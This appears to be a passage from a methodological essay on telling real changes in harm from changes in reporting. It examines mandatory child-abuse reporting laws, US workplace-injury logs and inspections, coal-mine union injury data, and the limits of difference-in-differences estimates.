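To tell new cases found from new abuse, Mathews, Bromfield and Walsh's *Comparing Reports of Child Sexual and Physical Abuse* (2020) compared Western Australia with Victoria, where professionals had been required to report both sexual and physical abuse since 1993. It also compared reports of sexual abuse with reports of physical abuse, which Western Australia's new duty did not cover. The study included reports from the general public and counted each reported child only once a year.

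| Children reported per 100,000 | 2008 | 2009 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia, sexual abuse (new duty in 2009) | 312 | 550 | 641 |
| Western Australia, physical abuse (no duty) | 379 | 485 | 409 |
| Victoria, sexual abuse (duty since 1993) | 333 | 334 | 580 |
| Victoria, physical abuse (duty since 1993) | 1,034 | 1,165 | 1,164 |

The number of children reported for suspected sexual abuse roughly doubled, from about 1,580 a year before the law to about 3,290 a year after it (excluding 2010, when a change of computer system lost two months of data). Teachers were therefore not just reporting children whom neighbours were already reporting, which would have raised the number of reports but not the number of children.

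In 2009, the rate of sexual abuse reports rose by 76% in Western Australia but did not change in Victoria. A national scandal would presumably have raised both. Reports of physical abuse in Western Australia also rose that year, by 28%, but they soon fell back towards their old level while reports of sexual abuse kept climbing. This helps rule out the possibility that Western Australians had, for some local reason, become more willing to report every kind of abuse. An outcome that a law does not cover can reveal influences that affect all outcomes at once, provided the law does not affect that outcome too.

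That condition probably didn't hold in the first year. Mathews, Bromfield and Walsh think the publicity around the new duty made people more alert to abuse in general. If so, the law partly caused the 28%, and an evaluator who subtracted it would understate the law's effect.

The comparison with Victoria also depends on the year in which it ends. Reports of sexual abuse there began to rise sharply in 2010, with no change in the law, and by 2012 they were 74% above their 2008 level, compared with 105% in Western Australia. A difference-in-differences estimate ending in 2009 would therefore put the law's effect at an increase of about three quarters, while one ending in 2012 would put it at only 18%. Mathews, Bromfield and Walsh attribute Victoria's rise to public inquiries into child abuse and the press coverage of them. These can't explain all of the rise, because the inquiries they name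 date from 2011 and 2012 and Victoria's largest jump came in 2010. The counts alone can't show whether the same influences reached Western Australia. If they did, the law's lasting effect was much smaller than its first-year effect, but if they were confined to Victoria, the 18% is far too low.

Still, the case that the law caused the jump in 2009 is strong. The jump happened in the state and year in which the law took effect, and it was largest for the type of abuse that the law covered. But the law's measured effect was on the number of children reported. The table would look the same if abuse in Western Australia had stayed constant in 2009 and the reporting probability had risen by 76%, or if abuse had fallen by 10% and the reporting probability had risen by 96%. Comparisons with Victoria and with physical abuse help to separate the law's effect from other causes of reporting, but they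 don't show whether the amount of abuse changed.

Comparisons of substantiated cases between states need even more care. Mathews (2014), in *Mandatory Reporting Laws and Identification of Child Abuse and Neglect*, compared two similar jurisdictions, only one of which had a reporting law for sexual abuse. The one with the law received twice as many reports and identified 4.73 times as many sexually abused children, so its reports must have been more than twice as likely to be substantiated. In Western Australia, however, introducing a law nearly halved the share of reports that were substantiated. Part of the 4.73-fold gap therefore probably reflects differences in how the two agencies investigated reports or what they counted as substantiated.

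People have misread Victoria's own history in a similar way. To show what a reporting law can do, Britain's Independent Inquiry into Child Sexual Abuse cited a six-fold rise between 1993 and 2012 in the rate of Victorian children whom the authorities identified as needing protection. But *Reports of child sexual abuse of boys and girls* (Mathews, Bromfield and colleagues, 2017) found that most of the increase in substantiations and other positive outcomes came between 2009 and 2012, about sixteen years after the law, and attributed it to a mixture of social, political and agency-related factors.

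### Asking adults about their childhoods

Surveys can reach victims unknown to any agency and help estimate how many cases agencies miss. Comparisons usually exaggerate this gap by setting an annual rate against a rate for the whole of childhood. In Australia, agencies substantiate sexual abuse for about 0.11% of children each year, whereas surveys suggest that about 14% of girls and 5% of boys experience it before the age of 16. A direct comparison would put the share of cases that agencies substantiate at about one in a hundred. Over sixteen years, however, 0.11% a year adds up to nearly 2% of children, if each case involves a different child. Agencies would then be substantiating only about one case in five.

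*Does mandatory reporting legislation increase contact with child protection?* (Tonmyr, Mathews and colleagues, 2018) used a survey to study how this share changed as Canada's provinces passed reporting laws between 1965 and 1981. In 2012, interviewers asked Canadians whether they had experienced specific kinds of abuse before age 16, and whether in those years they had seen or talked to anyone from a child protection organisation about difficulties at home. The analysis covered 18,561 adults and left out immigrants, whose abuse might have happened abroad. The share of victims who recalled such contact is a rough estimate of p that doesn't depend on agency files.

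Among adults who recalled sexual abuse, 6.2% of those born by 1965 had been in contact with an agency, compared with 8.2% of those born after 1965 but no later than the year of their province's law, and 24.1% of those born later. For physical abuse, the shares were 4.3%, 11.0% and 15.4%, and the increase from 11.0% to 15.4% could be due to chance.

This is the most direct evidence that victims became more likely to come to an agency's attention. It is weaker evidence that the laws were responsible because, as Tonmyr and colleagues acknowledge, much else changed in Canada over those decades. In their data, after adjustment for income, education and other differences, the odds of contact were 4.1 times as high in the youngest group as in the oldest among people who recalled sexual abuse, and 3.1 times as high among people who recalled none of the abuse in the survey. Some people in the second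 category may have suffered neglect, which the survey did not ask about. But agencies seem to have been reaching more families of every kind, and a reporting law is only one possible reason.

Surveys also capture only the abuse that people recognise as abuse and are willing to disclose to an interviewer. *Trends in child maltreatment in Germany* found that more adults reported childhood emotional abuse in a later survey than in an earlier one, mainly because of an increase among women aged 26 to 45. The paper suggests that this increase more likely reflects growing awareness after the abuse scandals of 2010 than a rise in abuse. A survey can independently measure a reporting law's effect on abuse only if the law and the publicity around it don't change people's recognition of abuse or willingness to disclose it.

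### When every adult must report, and when schools close

Some US states extend the duty to report child abuse from professionals to every adult. *Universal Mandatory Reporting Policies and the Odds of Identifying Child Physical Abuse* (Ho, Gross and Bettencourt, 2017) compared states with and without such laws, using national agency data for 2013. The study found no sign that universal duties led to more confirmed cases of physical abuse, and reports in states with these duties were less likely to be confirmed.

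The comparison covers a single year, so states with universal duties may have differed from the others all along. But it fits what one would expect from the marginal yield. A teacher sees the same children every day and can be trained in what to look for, while a passer-by has neither advantage. The gain from a reporting duty probably depends less on how many people it covers than on what they can notice.

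School closures during the pandemic showed how much the detection of child abuse depends on schools. Baron, Goldstein and Wallace (2020), in *Suffering in Silence*, used county data from Florida to estimate how many allegations of child maltreatment the state would normally have received in March and April 2020, the first two months of school closures. The state received about 15,000 (27%) fewer. Using data on school districts' staffing and spending, they attributed most of the shortfall to the closures.

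Abuse had more likely increased than fallen, because parents were losing jobs and children were at home all day. If it did not fall, p must have dropped by at least 27%, assuming that genuine allegations fell as much as mistaken ones. An official who judged child safety in Florida by the number of allegations would have concluded that children were safer that spring than in recent years. The closures in Florida lowered p by stopping professionals from seeing abuse, while the law in Western Australia raised it by making them more likely to report what they saw.

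### Was the American decline in sexual abuse real?

A falling count is harder to interpret when no single event explains it. The number of sexual abuse cases substantiated by US agencies fell by about 40% between 1992 and 2000, from roughly 150,000 a year to 90,000. In *Explanations for the Decline in Child Sexual Abuse Cases*, Finkelhor and Jones (2004) asked how much of this drop was a decline in abuse itself.

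Evaluators considered several reasons the count of cases might have fallen without a fall in abuse. Agencies might have begun to demand more evidence, or stopped handling cases in which the abuser was not a parent or carer. Professionals might have become warier of reporting after a public backlash against false accusations. Agencies in the 1980s might also have been working through a backlog of old cases, which later ran out.

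Finkelhor and Jones then looked for measures that these changes would not affect. In the national crime survey, which includes offences not reported to the police, sexual assaults on teenagers fell by more than half between 1993 and 2000. In an anonymous questionnaire given regularly in Minnesota schools, the share of pupils who said they had experienced sexual abuse fell by about a fifth between 1992 and 2001. Neither source relies on child protection agencies' records, so stricter agencies could not have caused either fall.

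Later evidence came from the National Incidence Study, a federal survey in which staff in schools, hospitals, police departments and other services record the maltreated children they encounter, including those whom nobody reports to an agency. Its fourth round, which Sedlak and colleagues published in 2010, estimated that the rate of sexual abuse was 44% lower in 2005–06 than in 1993.

Each of these measures has a weakness. The crime survey leaves out children under 12 and picks up few sexual assaults in any year. The Minnesota data cover only one state. Professionals who had become warier of reporting abuse might also have become slower to recognise it, in which case the incidence study would share the bias of the agency counts. Teenagers' willingness to disclose abuse might have changed, but awareness of sexual abuse was probably growing, and the German surveys suggest that awareness increases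 disclosure. Greater disclosure would make a real decline look smaller.

The measures have different faults but all show a decline, so the conclusion that abuse fell is fairly secure. The size of the fall is less certain. If Minnesota's pupils were typical of the country, a real fall in abuse would account for only about half of the fall in substantiated cases, and stricter agencies or less reporting would have to explain the rest. We can also learn little about reporting laws from the decline, because they were in force throughout.

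### The cost of additional reports

Critics of mandatory reporting argue that it intrudes on families and diverts money and staff from helping them. In Western Australia, sexual abuse investigations that did not end in substantiation rose from 291 a year to 1,036. About 745 more families a year went through such an investigation, compared with 167 more substantiated cases.

Mathews (2020), in *Strengthening Mandatory Reporting of Child Sexual Abuse in Europe*, a study for the Council of Europe that recommends such laws, replies that critics are mostly concerned with other kinds of maltreatment, such as neglect and emotional abuse. Sexual abuse reports from professionals who are required to report make up only 5–6% of all maltreatment reports, too few to overwhelm an agency. Even at Western Australia's peak in 2012, one child in 156 was the subject of a report, which is two or three children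 a year in a school of 400. Defenders add that many children in unsubstantiated cases need help anyway.

The reply is convincing about agencies' workload but less so about families, because an investigation is just as hard on a family when few others are being investigated. The claim that unsubstantiated cases lead to useful help remains untested in Western Australia, because the 2016 study had no data on the services children received.

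*Mandatory reporting of child abuse and marginalised families* (Douglas and Walsh, 2015) describes a further concern, that parents will avoid seeking help if they fear that a doctor or social worker will report them. If so, a reporting law would make professionals more likely to report abuse they see but less likely to see it. Agency data can't reveal the second effect, because a family that stays away leaves no record. A survey such as Canada's could, if it asked about contact with doctors and other services as well as with child protection.

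Whether reporting improves children's lives is a separate matter again. Tonmyr and colleagues call it an "important, unanswered question".

### England's new duty

A new duty to report child sexual abuse in England will soon provide another test. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which creates the duty, became law on 29 April 2026. The duty will start at least twelve months later, the Home Office minister Sarah Jones told Parliament in a written answer, *Offences against Children* (2026).

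The duty is narrower than Western Australia's. According to the government's factsheet on the Act, it applies to people who work or volunteer with children in regulated roles, and only when they witness abuse or when a child or an abuser tells them about it. Suspicious signs alone do not trigger it. Failing to report is not a crime, because ministers feared that criminal penalties would deter volunteers, but people who fail to report may lose the right to work with children. Anyone who obstructs a report can go to prison for up to seven years.

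The official forecast is very small compared with the increases seen in Australia. The Home Office's impact assessment, *Mandatory Reporting Duty for Child Sexual Abuse* (2025), forecasts that police-recorded offences will rise by 0.1% to 0.5% and referrals to social services by 770 to 2,300, on the grounds that official guidance already tells professionals to report and most people would report a direct disclosure anyway. The Regulatory Policy Committee's opinion on the assessment, also titled *Mandatory Reporting Duty for Child Sexual Abuse* (2025), gives the central estimate as 310 more recorded offences a year, on a baseline of about 102,000.

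An earlier Home Office assessment had forecast a larger rise in referrals, of 1–3%, and experts told the local-government magazine The MJ that even this might be too low. Mandate Now accepts the figure of 310 and regards it as proof that the duty is too weak to be worth having. The Home Office admits that it has little evidence to base a forecast on.

If the forecast is right, nobody will be able to see the duty's effect in the totals. The Home Office assumes that recorded offences would grow by 2.6–3.7% a year without the duty, which is about ten times the central estimate of its effect. A drop in abuse would be even harder to detect. On the central estimate, the duty would break even by preventing 775 offences over ten years, fewer than one for every thousand that the police record, so nobody could tell from the annual count whether it had paid for itself.

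The impact assessment says that attributing changes to the duty would be "fundamentally challenging, if not impossible", and recommends focusing on whether organisations carry it out properly. One avoidable part of the difficulty is that police and social services do not routinely record how a case reached them, so they will be unable to identify the cases the duty brought in. Before the duty starts, they could begin recording who makes each report, which would let evaluators at least calculate the duty's marginal yield, as they can for Western Australia. The government has promised a review five years after the duty starts, which will be too late to collect the baseline.

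## How have evaluators of workplace-injury rules told safer work from changed record-keeping?

American employers write the main official record of injuries in their own workplaces, and they often gain from a low count, whereas teachers and doctors who must report child abuse seldom do. The federal regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), requires most businesses with more than ten employees to keep a log of work-related injuries and illnesses. An injury belongs in the log if it causes death, loss of consciousness, time off work, restricted duties or a transfer to another job, or if it needs more than first aid (OSHA, 2019). The employer decides whether a case meets that test and whether work caused it.

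National statistics depend on the same decisions. Each year the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) asks a sample of employers for figures from their logs and uses them to estimate injuries nationwide (Wiatrowski, 2004, *Occupational injury and illness*).

### Reasons to leave an injury out

OSHA uses the injury rates that employers submit to help decide whom to inspect, so recording fewer injuries makes an inspection less likely. Employers also need a below-average rate to join and stay in the agency's Voluntary Protection Programs, which officially recognise safe workplaces. Some employers tie bonuses to the number of injuries, which can give workers a reason not to report them. Federal rules allow these bonuses but forbid employers to use them to penalise anyone for reporting an injury.

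Many employers also fail to send in their figures. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, estimated that 451,000 establishments should have sent OSHA an injury summary for 2016, but only 159,000 (35%) did.

A 1981 change in inspection policy made it possible to test whether employers respond to these incentives. Late that year, federal inspectors and those of several states began checking a plant's injury records on arrival to decide whether to inspect it. A plant with a low logged rate could expect them to leave. *The Effect of OSHA Records-Check Inspections on Reported Occupational Injuries* (Ruser and Smith, 1988) compared changes in logged rates between states and industries that used this procedure and those that did not. Among 3,059 uninspected plants, logged rates fell by 5–14% where the procedure could apply, depending on the statistical model.

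Nobody inspected these plants, so repairs ordered by inspectors can't explain the 5–14% fall in their logged injury rates. Managers could have lowered the rates by preventing injuries or by not recording them, and the comparison doesn't separate the two. Leaving out a doubtful case costs nothing, whereas guarding a machine costs money, so under-recording probably explains much of the fall, and any improvement in safety explains only part of it.

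Enforcement can also increase the number of injuries recorded. In the late 1980s, OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping. Recorded injury rates at very large manufacturing plants then more than doubled, according to Levine's (2012) congressional testimony on workplace inspections. If these plants had not become more dangerous, they must previously have logged fewer than half of their injuries. An evaluator therefore needs to know what the regulator was punishing at the time, since penalties for bad records make injuries more likely to be reported and penalties for high injury rates make them less likely to be.

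### The long decline in logged injuries

Between 1992 and 2003, the number of injuries and illnesses in the BLS survey fell by 35.8%. Labor secretaries presented the fall as evidence of safer workplaces, while Azaroff and colleagues suspected that workers had become more afraid to report. Friedman (2007), summarising a study written with Forst, attributes most of the fall to changes in the record-keeping rules.

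The study used join-point regression, a method that finds where a trend bends. A computer program fits a straight line to the logarithm of the yearly count, so that the slope represents an annual percentage change, and then tests whether the line fits better with one or more bends in it. With one bend, the model is

ln R = a + b × t + d × max(0, t − τ)

where t is the year and τ is the year of the bend. The slope is b before the bend and b + d after it. The researchers allowed up to three bends, and the program chose the number and the dates from the data.

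It placed changes in the injury trend at 1995 and 2001. Recorded injuries fell 0.5% a year in 1992–94, 3.1% a year in 1995–2000 and 8.3% a year in 2001–03.

Friedman and Forst linked each bend in the trend to a change in the rules. Before 1995, employers had to let OSHA see their records during visits. From that year, the agency collected data by mail or electronically. Friedman and Forst argue that employers then recorded less because they had little reason to expect anyone to ask for the originals. OSHA also used the new data to calculate each establishment's injury rate and choose targets for enforcement, which gave employers another reason to record less.

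The later change, which took effect in January 2002, redefined a recordable case. Closing a cut with a butterfly bandage now counted as first aid, so employers no longer had to log it. They also no longer had to treat every recurrence after 30 days as a new case. But they now had to log any needle stick that might have exposed a worker to someone else's blood, even if the worker needed no treatment. Wiatrowski notes that employers used only the new definitions in 2002, so the BLS had no 2002 figures under the old ones with which to measure the net effect.

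To estimate how much of the fall was due to record-keeping, Friedman and Forst extended the 1992–94 trend to 2003. At that rate, the yearly injury count would have dropped by about 408,000. It actually dropped by 2.4 million, and they attributed the other 2 million, or 83%, to the rule changes.

### How far the 83% can be trusted

The 2 million includes the effect of everything that changed after 1994, and it depends on a trend fitted to only three yearly figures. The margin of error for that trend ran from a fall of about 3% a year to a rise of about 2%. A steady fall of 3% a year would have reduced injuries by nearly 2 million by 2003, leaving only about a fifth of the drop to be explained by the rule changes.

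Injury counts also depend on how much people work. Employment grew every year until 2000, so the injury rate per 100 full-time workers was already falling by 2.5% a year in 1992–94. Extending that trend to 2003 would account for more than half of the fall in the rate. Under-recording lowers the count and the rate by the same proportion, although Friedman and Forst preferred to analyse counts because they thought it biased the rates. In an analysis of rates, the change in trend at 2001 falls just short of statistical significance.

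Sources also disagree about when the new definitions took effect. Friedman says they already applied to injuries from 2001, because employers report each year's figures early in the following year. Wiatrowski says employers first applied them to cases from 2002, and the old series ended with 2001. The BLS ran the survey, so Wiatrowski's BLS account is probably right. In that case, the 7.7% drop between 2000 and 2001 happened under the old definitions, which makes the recession that began in 2001 a more plausible cause.

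Friedman and Forst also compared the logs with records that employers do not write.

| Series | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries and illnesses in employers' logs | 1992–2003 | 35.8% fall |
| Deaths from injuries at work | 1992–2003 | 8.3% fall |
| Work injuries treated in emergency departments | 1996–2003 | 3.3 million to 3.4 million |
| Severe work injuries in an Illinois trauma registry | 1995–2003 | No significant fall |

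The study's best evidence comes from emergency departments. Between 1996 and 2003, the number of injuries employers logged fell by about 30%, while hospitals treated roughly as many injured workers as before. OSHA's record-keeping rules do not govern how emergency departments record patients, so the hospital data are independent of changes to those rules. The hospital figures are estimates from a sample, and employment grew over the period, so work may have become somewhat safer. But so wide a gap is hard to explain unless employers were logging a smaller share of injuries.

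Deaths are more ambiguous. The BLS compiles them from more than 30 data sources, as Gomes, Parasram and colleagues (2023), in *Time series, seasonality and trend evaluation of 7 years (2015–2021)*, note, so an employer can't easily keep one out. They fell much less than logged injuries. However, they dropped in 1995 and again in 2001–03, close to both bends in the logs. Changing how employers keep logs does not stop people from dying, so part of each bend may reflect a real improvement. (The causes of death at work also differ from the causes of sprained backs, so the two need not move together.)

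Workers' compensation claims are another possible check, but they are hard to interpret for this period. High compensation costs had given employers more reason to prevent injuries and had also prompted new legislation, so a fall in claims could reflect safer work or a change in the law.

The evidence suggests that changes in record-keeping explain a substantial part of the decline, but the 83% figure is far too precise. Friedman also distinguishes the decline from the total number of missed injuries, which other researchers have estimated from overlapping lists.

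Comparing different injuries within the same logs can partly separate safer work from changed record-keeping. In *The Association of the Original OSHA Chemical Hazard Communication Standard with Reductions*, Oleinick applied join-point regression separately to injuries from chemical, noxious or allergenic exposures and to all other injuries. OSHA had predicted that its chemical hazard rule would reduce the exposure injuries by 20% over 20 years. The rule should change only the trend in exposure injuries, whereas a general change in log-keeping should change both trends. The comparison works as long as employers are no more likely to start omitting one kind of injury than the other.

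A new law can also increase recorded injuries. In Türkiye, they rose from 627 per 100,000 in 2012, the year of a major safety law, to 2,864 in 2019, while recorded occupational diseases rose only from 3.3 to 7.4. *Asymmetric impact of the 2012 Occupational Health and Safety Law*, an interrupted time series analysis, estimates that the law immediately raised the recorded injury rate by 584 per 100,000 and that the rate then climbed faster than before. A safety law is very unlikely to have made work four and a half times as dangerous, so most of the rise must come from fuller recording.

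### Random inspections and compensation claims

Inspections are difficult to evaluate even with perfect records. Inspectors often visit because of an accident or a complaint, so the workplaces they inspect tend to be more dangerous than others. Injuries also tend to fall after an unusually bad year, whether or not an inspector comes. In addition, inspectors often find incomplete injury logs and order employers to correct them, and the added entries can make an inspection appear to cause injuries.

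Between 1996 and 2006, California's regulator, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) used these inspections to avoid the problem of inspectors choosing workplaces that had just had accidents. It compared 409 randomly inspected businesses with 409 controls, all with a single site. Each control was the business in the same industry and region with the number of employees closest to that of its inspected counterpart.

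The difference-in-differences analysis allowed for each business's usual level of injuries and for changes common to every business in a given year. Injuries had followed similar trends in the two groups before the inspections, which makes it more plausible that the trends would have stayed similar without the inspections.

Levine and colleagues counted workers' compensation claims instead of cases in OSHA logs. Workers' compensation is insurance that pays for medical care and lost wages after an injury at work. OSHA tells employers to decide separately whether a case belongs in the log and whether it qualifies for compensation, so correcting a log does not create a claim. Levine argued in the testimony that inspections don't change the incentives for keeping compensation records. If so, claims are a measure of injuries that is independent of how inspections change record-keeping in the logs.

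Inspections reduced injury claims by 9.4% and the cost of claims by 26%. The reduction appeared to last for at least five years, the longest period the study covered. It was not explained by fewer workers being at risk of injury. Inspection raised employment by an estimated 2.7%, though that difference could easily be due to chance, and about as many inspected businesses survived as in the control group.

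Gomes and colleagues cite an OSHA estimate that fewer than 40% of eligible workers apply for compensation, so claims data omit many injuries. This does not bias the estimated percentage change in injuries as long as inspections leave the reporting rate unchanged. But if the share of injured workers who claimed dropped from 40% to just over 36% after an inspection, claims would fall by 9.4% without any improvement in safety. An employer might discourage claims after an unpleasant visit. Workers might also learn more about their rights from an inspection and claim more often, in which case the study would understate the improvement.

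The cost of claims helps show whether workers had simply stopped reporting minor injuries. A worker is much more likely to forgo a claim for a small cut than for a crushed hand. If inspections had only discouraged minor claims, the number of claims would have fallen by a larger percentage than their total cost, and the average claim would have become more expensive. Instead, claims fell 9.4% and their cost fell 26%, which implies that the average claim became about 18% cheaper.

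This makes it unlikely that missing minor claims explain the result, although it doesn't rule out every change in reporting. A few very expensive injuries can dominate the total cost. Employers can also reduce the cost of a claim by giving an injured worker light work, so that the worker loses fewer wages.

The Department of Labor's review of *Randomized Government Safety Inspections* rates the study's evidence of cause and effect as moderate because the comparison as a whole was not random. Cal/OSHA selected businesses for inspection at random, but the researchers did not have the list it drew from, so they had to choose their own controls. Some of these may have been businesses that Cal/OSHA selected but inspectors decided not to visit.

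### Why random assignment would not have been enough

Suppose the researchers had obtained the list and compared selected with unselected businesses, but had measured injuries with OSHA logs. The two groups would have been alike before the inspections, but inspectors would then have corrected the logs only at the businesses they inspected. If true injuries at those businesses fell by 9.4% and the share logged rose from 50% to 60%, they would log about 9% more injuries than the others.

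That experiment would correctly measure how inspections affect logged injuries, but using its result to judge safety would lead to the wrong conclusion. A rise in the share of injuries logged from 50% to just over 55% would hide the entire improvement.

The same three researchers later studied a federal programme that used a real lottery. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the work, describes 13,251 establishments that took part between 2001 and 2010. The researchers used OSHA's own data to measure injuries that involved days away from work. Establishments selected by the lottery had 3% fewer of these injuries over the year of selection and the next three years. A difference at least that large would occur about 7% of the time if selection had no effect.

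The effect of being inspected was probably larger than the effect of being selected for inspection, because only about 80% of the selected establishments were inspected, while 24% of the unselected ones were inspected within the following three years. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates that each inspection reduced serious injuries by 9% over five years.

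The lottery gave these studies a better comparison group than the Californian study had, but changes in recording could more easily distort their injury data. If inspections led employers to record injuries more fully, the true reduction was larger than the estimates. But the programme targeted workplaces with high injury rates, so managers who did not want another visit had a reason to log fewer injuries.

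A manager could also give an injured worker light duties, which would keep the case out of the count of injuries with days away and could make the injury look less severe in the logs. Nationally, logged cases with days away from work fell by 43.6% between 1992 and 2003, while cases with light duties, logged as restricted work or a job transfer, rose for much of the period.

The Californian study and the 2023 study both found a reduction in injuries of about 9%. The match is partly a coincidence, because they cover different employers and kinds of injury. One study has imperfect controls, and the other uses an outcome that employers can influence. Because these weaknesses differ, it is somewhat reassuring that both studies found fewer injuries.

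### Minor and severe injuries in coal mines

Employers and workers have much more choice about recording a bruise than about recording a death. Comparing minor with severe injuries can therefore reveal a change in reporting. If a rule changes the true rates of both by the same proportion, and the reporting probability for severe injuries stays constant, then

change in ln R(minor) − change in ln R(severe) = change in ln p(minor)

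Dividing recorded minor injuries by recorded severe injuries cancels out exposure and the harm rate. If recorded severe injuries fell by 20% while recorded minor injuries rose by 10%, for example, the probability of reporting a minor injury would have risen by about 38%. This calculation can also compare two groups of workplaces in the same period.

*Coal Mine Safety* (Morantz 2013) used this kind of comparison to study unions. The United Mine Workers had campaigned for safety since 1890, and its local committees could shut down dangerous parts of a mine. Yet most studies of the 1970s and 1980s that found a difference showed more recorded injuries at union mines. Some researchers suggested that union miners were less motivated or that the union's system for allocating jobs made work more dangerous.

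A 1982 report for the National Research Council hinted that union mines might have recorded more disabling injuries than non-union mines because they reported them more fully. The difference disappeared when the researchers counted only deaths, permanent disabilities and injuries from causes such as roof falls and machinery, which they thought mines reported more consistently.

Morantz studied American underground bituminous coal mines from 1993 to 2010, combining accident reports to the federal mine safety regulator with energy department data on each mine's union status, geology and extraction methods. Union mines had 14–32% fewer traumatic injuries and 29–83% fewer deaths than comparable non-union mines (95% confidence intervals), but they recorded more non-traumatic injuries and more injuries in total.

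The most likely explanation is that union mines were safer and their miners were more willing to report minor injuries, or their managers more willing to record them. If union mines were also more likely to report a traumatic injury when one occurred, the true difference in traumatic injuries was even larger than Morantz estimated.

This comparison assumes that safer work reduces minor and severe injuries in the same proportion, which may not be true. A union might be good at preventing roof collapses and have no effect on strained backs, or miners at union mines might do different work. Morantz controlled for many features of the mines, but unions weren't randomly assigned to them. The opposite results for minor and severe injuries are good evidence that reporting differed, but they can't show exactly how much.

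### The duty to report severe injuries within 24 hours

Before 2015, employers had to notify OSHA promptly only of deaths and of accidents that put several workers in hospital. Michaels (2016), who led the agency, writes in *Year One of OSHA's Severe Injury Reporting Program* that when it investigated a death, it often found that other workers had already been seriously injured at the same place. Since 1 January 2015, employers under federal OSHA have had to report every work-related inpatient hospitalisation, amputation or loss of an eye within 24 hours. They must report deaths within eight hours.

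In the first year, according to OSHA, employers reported 10,388 severe injuries, including 7,636 hospitalisations and 2,644 amputations. In most cases the agency worked with the employer to find and remove the hazard, so the reporting duty could plausibly have prevented later injuries. But no equivalent count existed for earlier years, so the reports can't show whether it did.

Many employers did not report severe injuries as required. An audit by the Department of Labor's Office of Inspector General (2018) quotes an estimate by OSHA's former head that perhaps 50% or more went unreported. That estimate was not an audit finding, but it agrees with a study of amputations in one state, cited by Gomes and colleagues, in which employers reported fewer than half to OSHA in the first 17 months.

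An amputation is too obvious to miss, so the missing reports must have been lost after the injury was noticed. Some employers probably did not know about the new duty, and others may have chosen to ignore it. A severe injury is therefore not necessarily a good anchor outcome if only the employer can report it. The national count of deaths is more reliable, partly because the Bureau of Labor Statistics can learn of a death from many sources besides the employer.

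Gomes and colleagues analysed 70,241 severe injury reports from 2015 to 2021. The yearly number rose from 9,852 in 2015 to 11,156 in 2018, stayed almost level in 2019, and fell to 8,915 in 2020 and 8,704 in 2021. Their data, downloaded in 2022, contain about 5% fewer reports for 2015 than OSHA had announced, a discrepancy larger than the increase in either of the next two years.

The 13% rise in reported severe injuries between 2015 and 2018 could reflect more work, more dangerous work or better compliance. If employers reported 45% of severe injuries in 2015, an increase to 51% by 2018 would explain the whole rise. Reported hospitalisations rose by 15% and amputations by only 6%, which might mean that employers were learning which hospital stays they had to report. An amputation is usually easier to recognise than a reportable hospital stay, and OSHA's guidance has separate entries on whether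 a night in hospital or an admission to the emergency room counts. But hospitalisations themselves could also have become more common.

The fall in 2020 coincided with the pandemic, when many workplaces closed or cut their hours, so exposure must have dropped. Gomes and colleagues adjusted the monthly counts for season but not for hours worked. They suggest using the reports as a timely indicator of injury trends, which would be reasonable for spotting a new hazard in a particular industry. To judge whether work had become safer, an evaluator would also need to know the hours worked and to check the reports regularly against hospital records.

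## When does comparison with a control group still reveal the real effect?

Assigning inspections by lottery does not prevent inspectors from correcting the injury logs of the workplaces they visit. Control groups of every kind have the same limit, which we can state exactly using the accounting identity.

### What remains after subtraction

Suppose one state adopts a reporting rule and its neighbour does not. An evaluator divides each state's recorded count by its exposure, takes logarithms, and subtracts the neighbour's change from the change in the state with the rule. If harm rates and reporting probabilities would both have followed parallel trends without the rule, everything the states have in common cancels, which leaves

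difference-in-differences estimate = effect of the rule on ln h + effect of the rule on ln p

Evaluators usually defend this kind of study by arguing that the trends were parallel, often with a graph of the years before the rule. That argument is about what would have happened without the rule, so even if it is correct, the estimate is still the sum of a real effect and a detection effect. The estimate equals the real effect only if the rule did not change p.

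In the following example, better equipment reduces injuries by 5% in both states, and the rule prevents a further 10% in the state that adopts it.

| | True injuries | Share reported | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with the rule, before | 2,000 | 30% | 600 |
| State with the rule, after | 1,710 | 40% | 684 |
| Neighbour, before | 2,000 | 30% | 600 |
| Neighbour, after | 1,900 | 30% | 570 |

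The second state is an ideal control group because both states start with the same number of injuries and the same reporting, and share the same trend. Yet recorded injuries rise by 14% in the state with the rule and fall by 5% in the other, so the evaluator concludes that the rule increased injuries by 20%. In logarithms, the estimate of 0.182 is the sum of a real effect of −0.105 and a detection effect of 0.288.

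Under-reporting that stays constant cancels out when the comparison uses logarithms of the counts, even if it is much worse in one place than in another. Suppose that neither of two states has a rule, injuries fall from 1,000 to 900 in both, and one state always records 60% of them while the other records 20%. Recorded injuries fall by 60 in the first state and by 20 in the second, so comparing plain counts would suggest that the first had prevented 40 more injuries. But both counts fell by 10%, so their logarithms fell by the same amount and the difference is zero.

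In exchange, the evaluator has to assume that harm would have changed by the same percentage in both places, not by the same number of incidents. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (2020) proves that trends remain parallel on every such scale only under a stronger condition, which concerns the whole distribution of outcomes without the policy, not just the average.

Four main methods can separate the real effect from the detection effect. Each replaces the assumption that reporting did not change with another assumption, which may or may not be easier to believe.

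### Measuring the harm outside the reporting channel

An evaluator can repeat the comparison using a source of harm data that is independent of the official records, as the Californian inspection study did with compensation claims. If the rule does not change the share of harms recorded in this second source, the estimate based on it is the real effect. Subtracting that estimate from the one based on official records gives the detection effect.

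Vollaard and Hamed (2012), in *Why the Police Have an Effect on Violent Crime After All*, studied police numbers in 21 areas of England and Wales between 2001 and 2008. They separately estimated the effect of additional police on the crimes that police recorded and on the crimes that people described to the British Crime Survey. Like Schneider's household surveys in Portland, that survey does not rely on police records.

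The two estimates were similar for property crime but differed for violent crime. Vollaard and Hamed concluded that larger police forces reduce crime but also increase the share of crime, especially violent crime, that enters police statistics. They found this bias to be large, whereas Levitt had judged it relatively small in American data. Presumably burglary victims often need a police report for their insurance however many officers there are, while a fight outside a pub is more likely to be recorded if an officer is nearby. Whatever the reason, an evaluator can't apply a correction estimated for one kind of harm to another.

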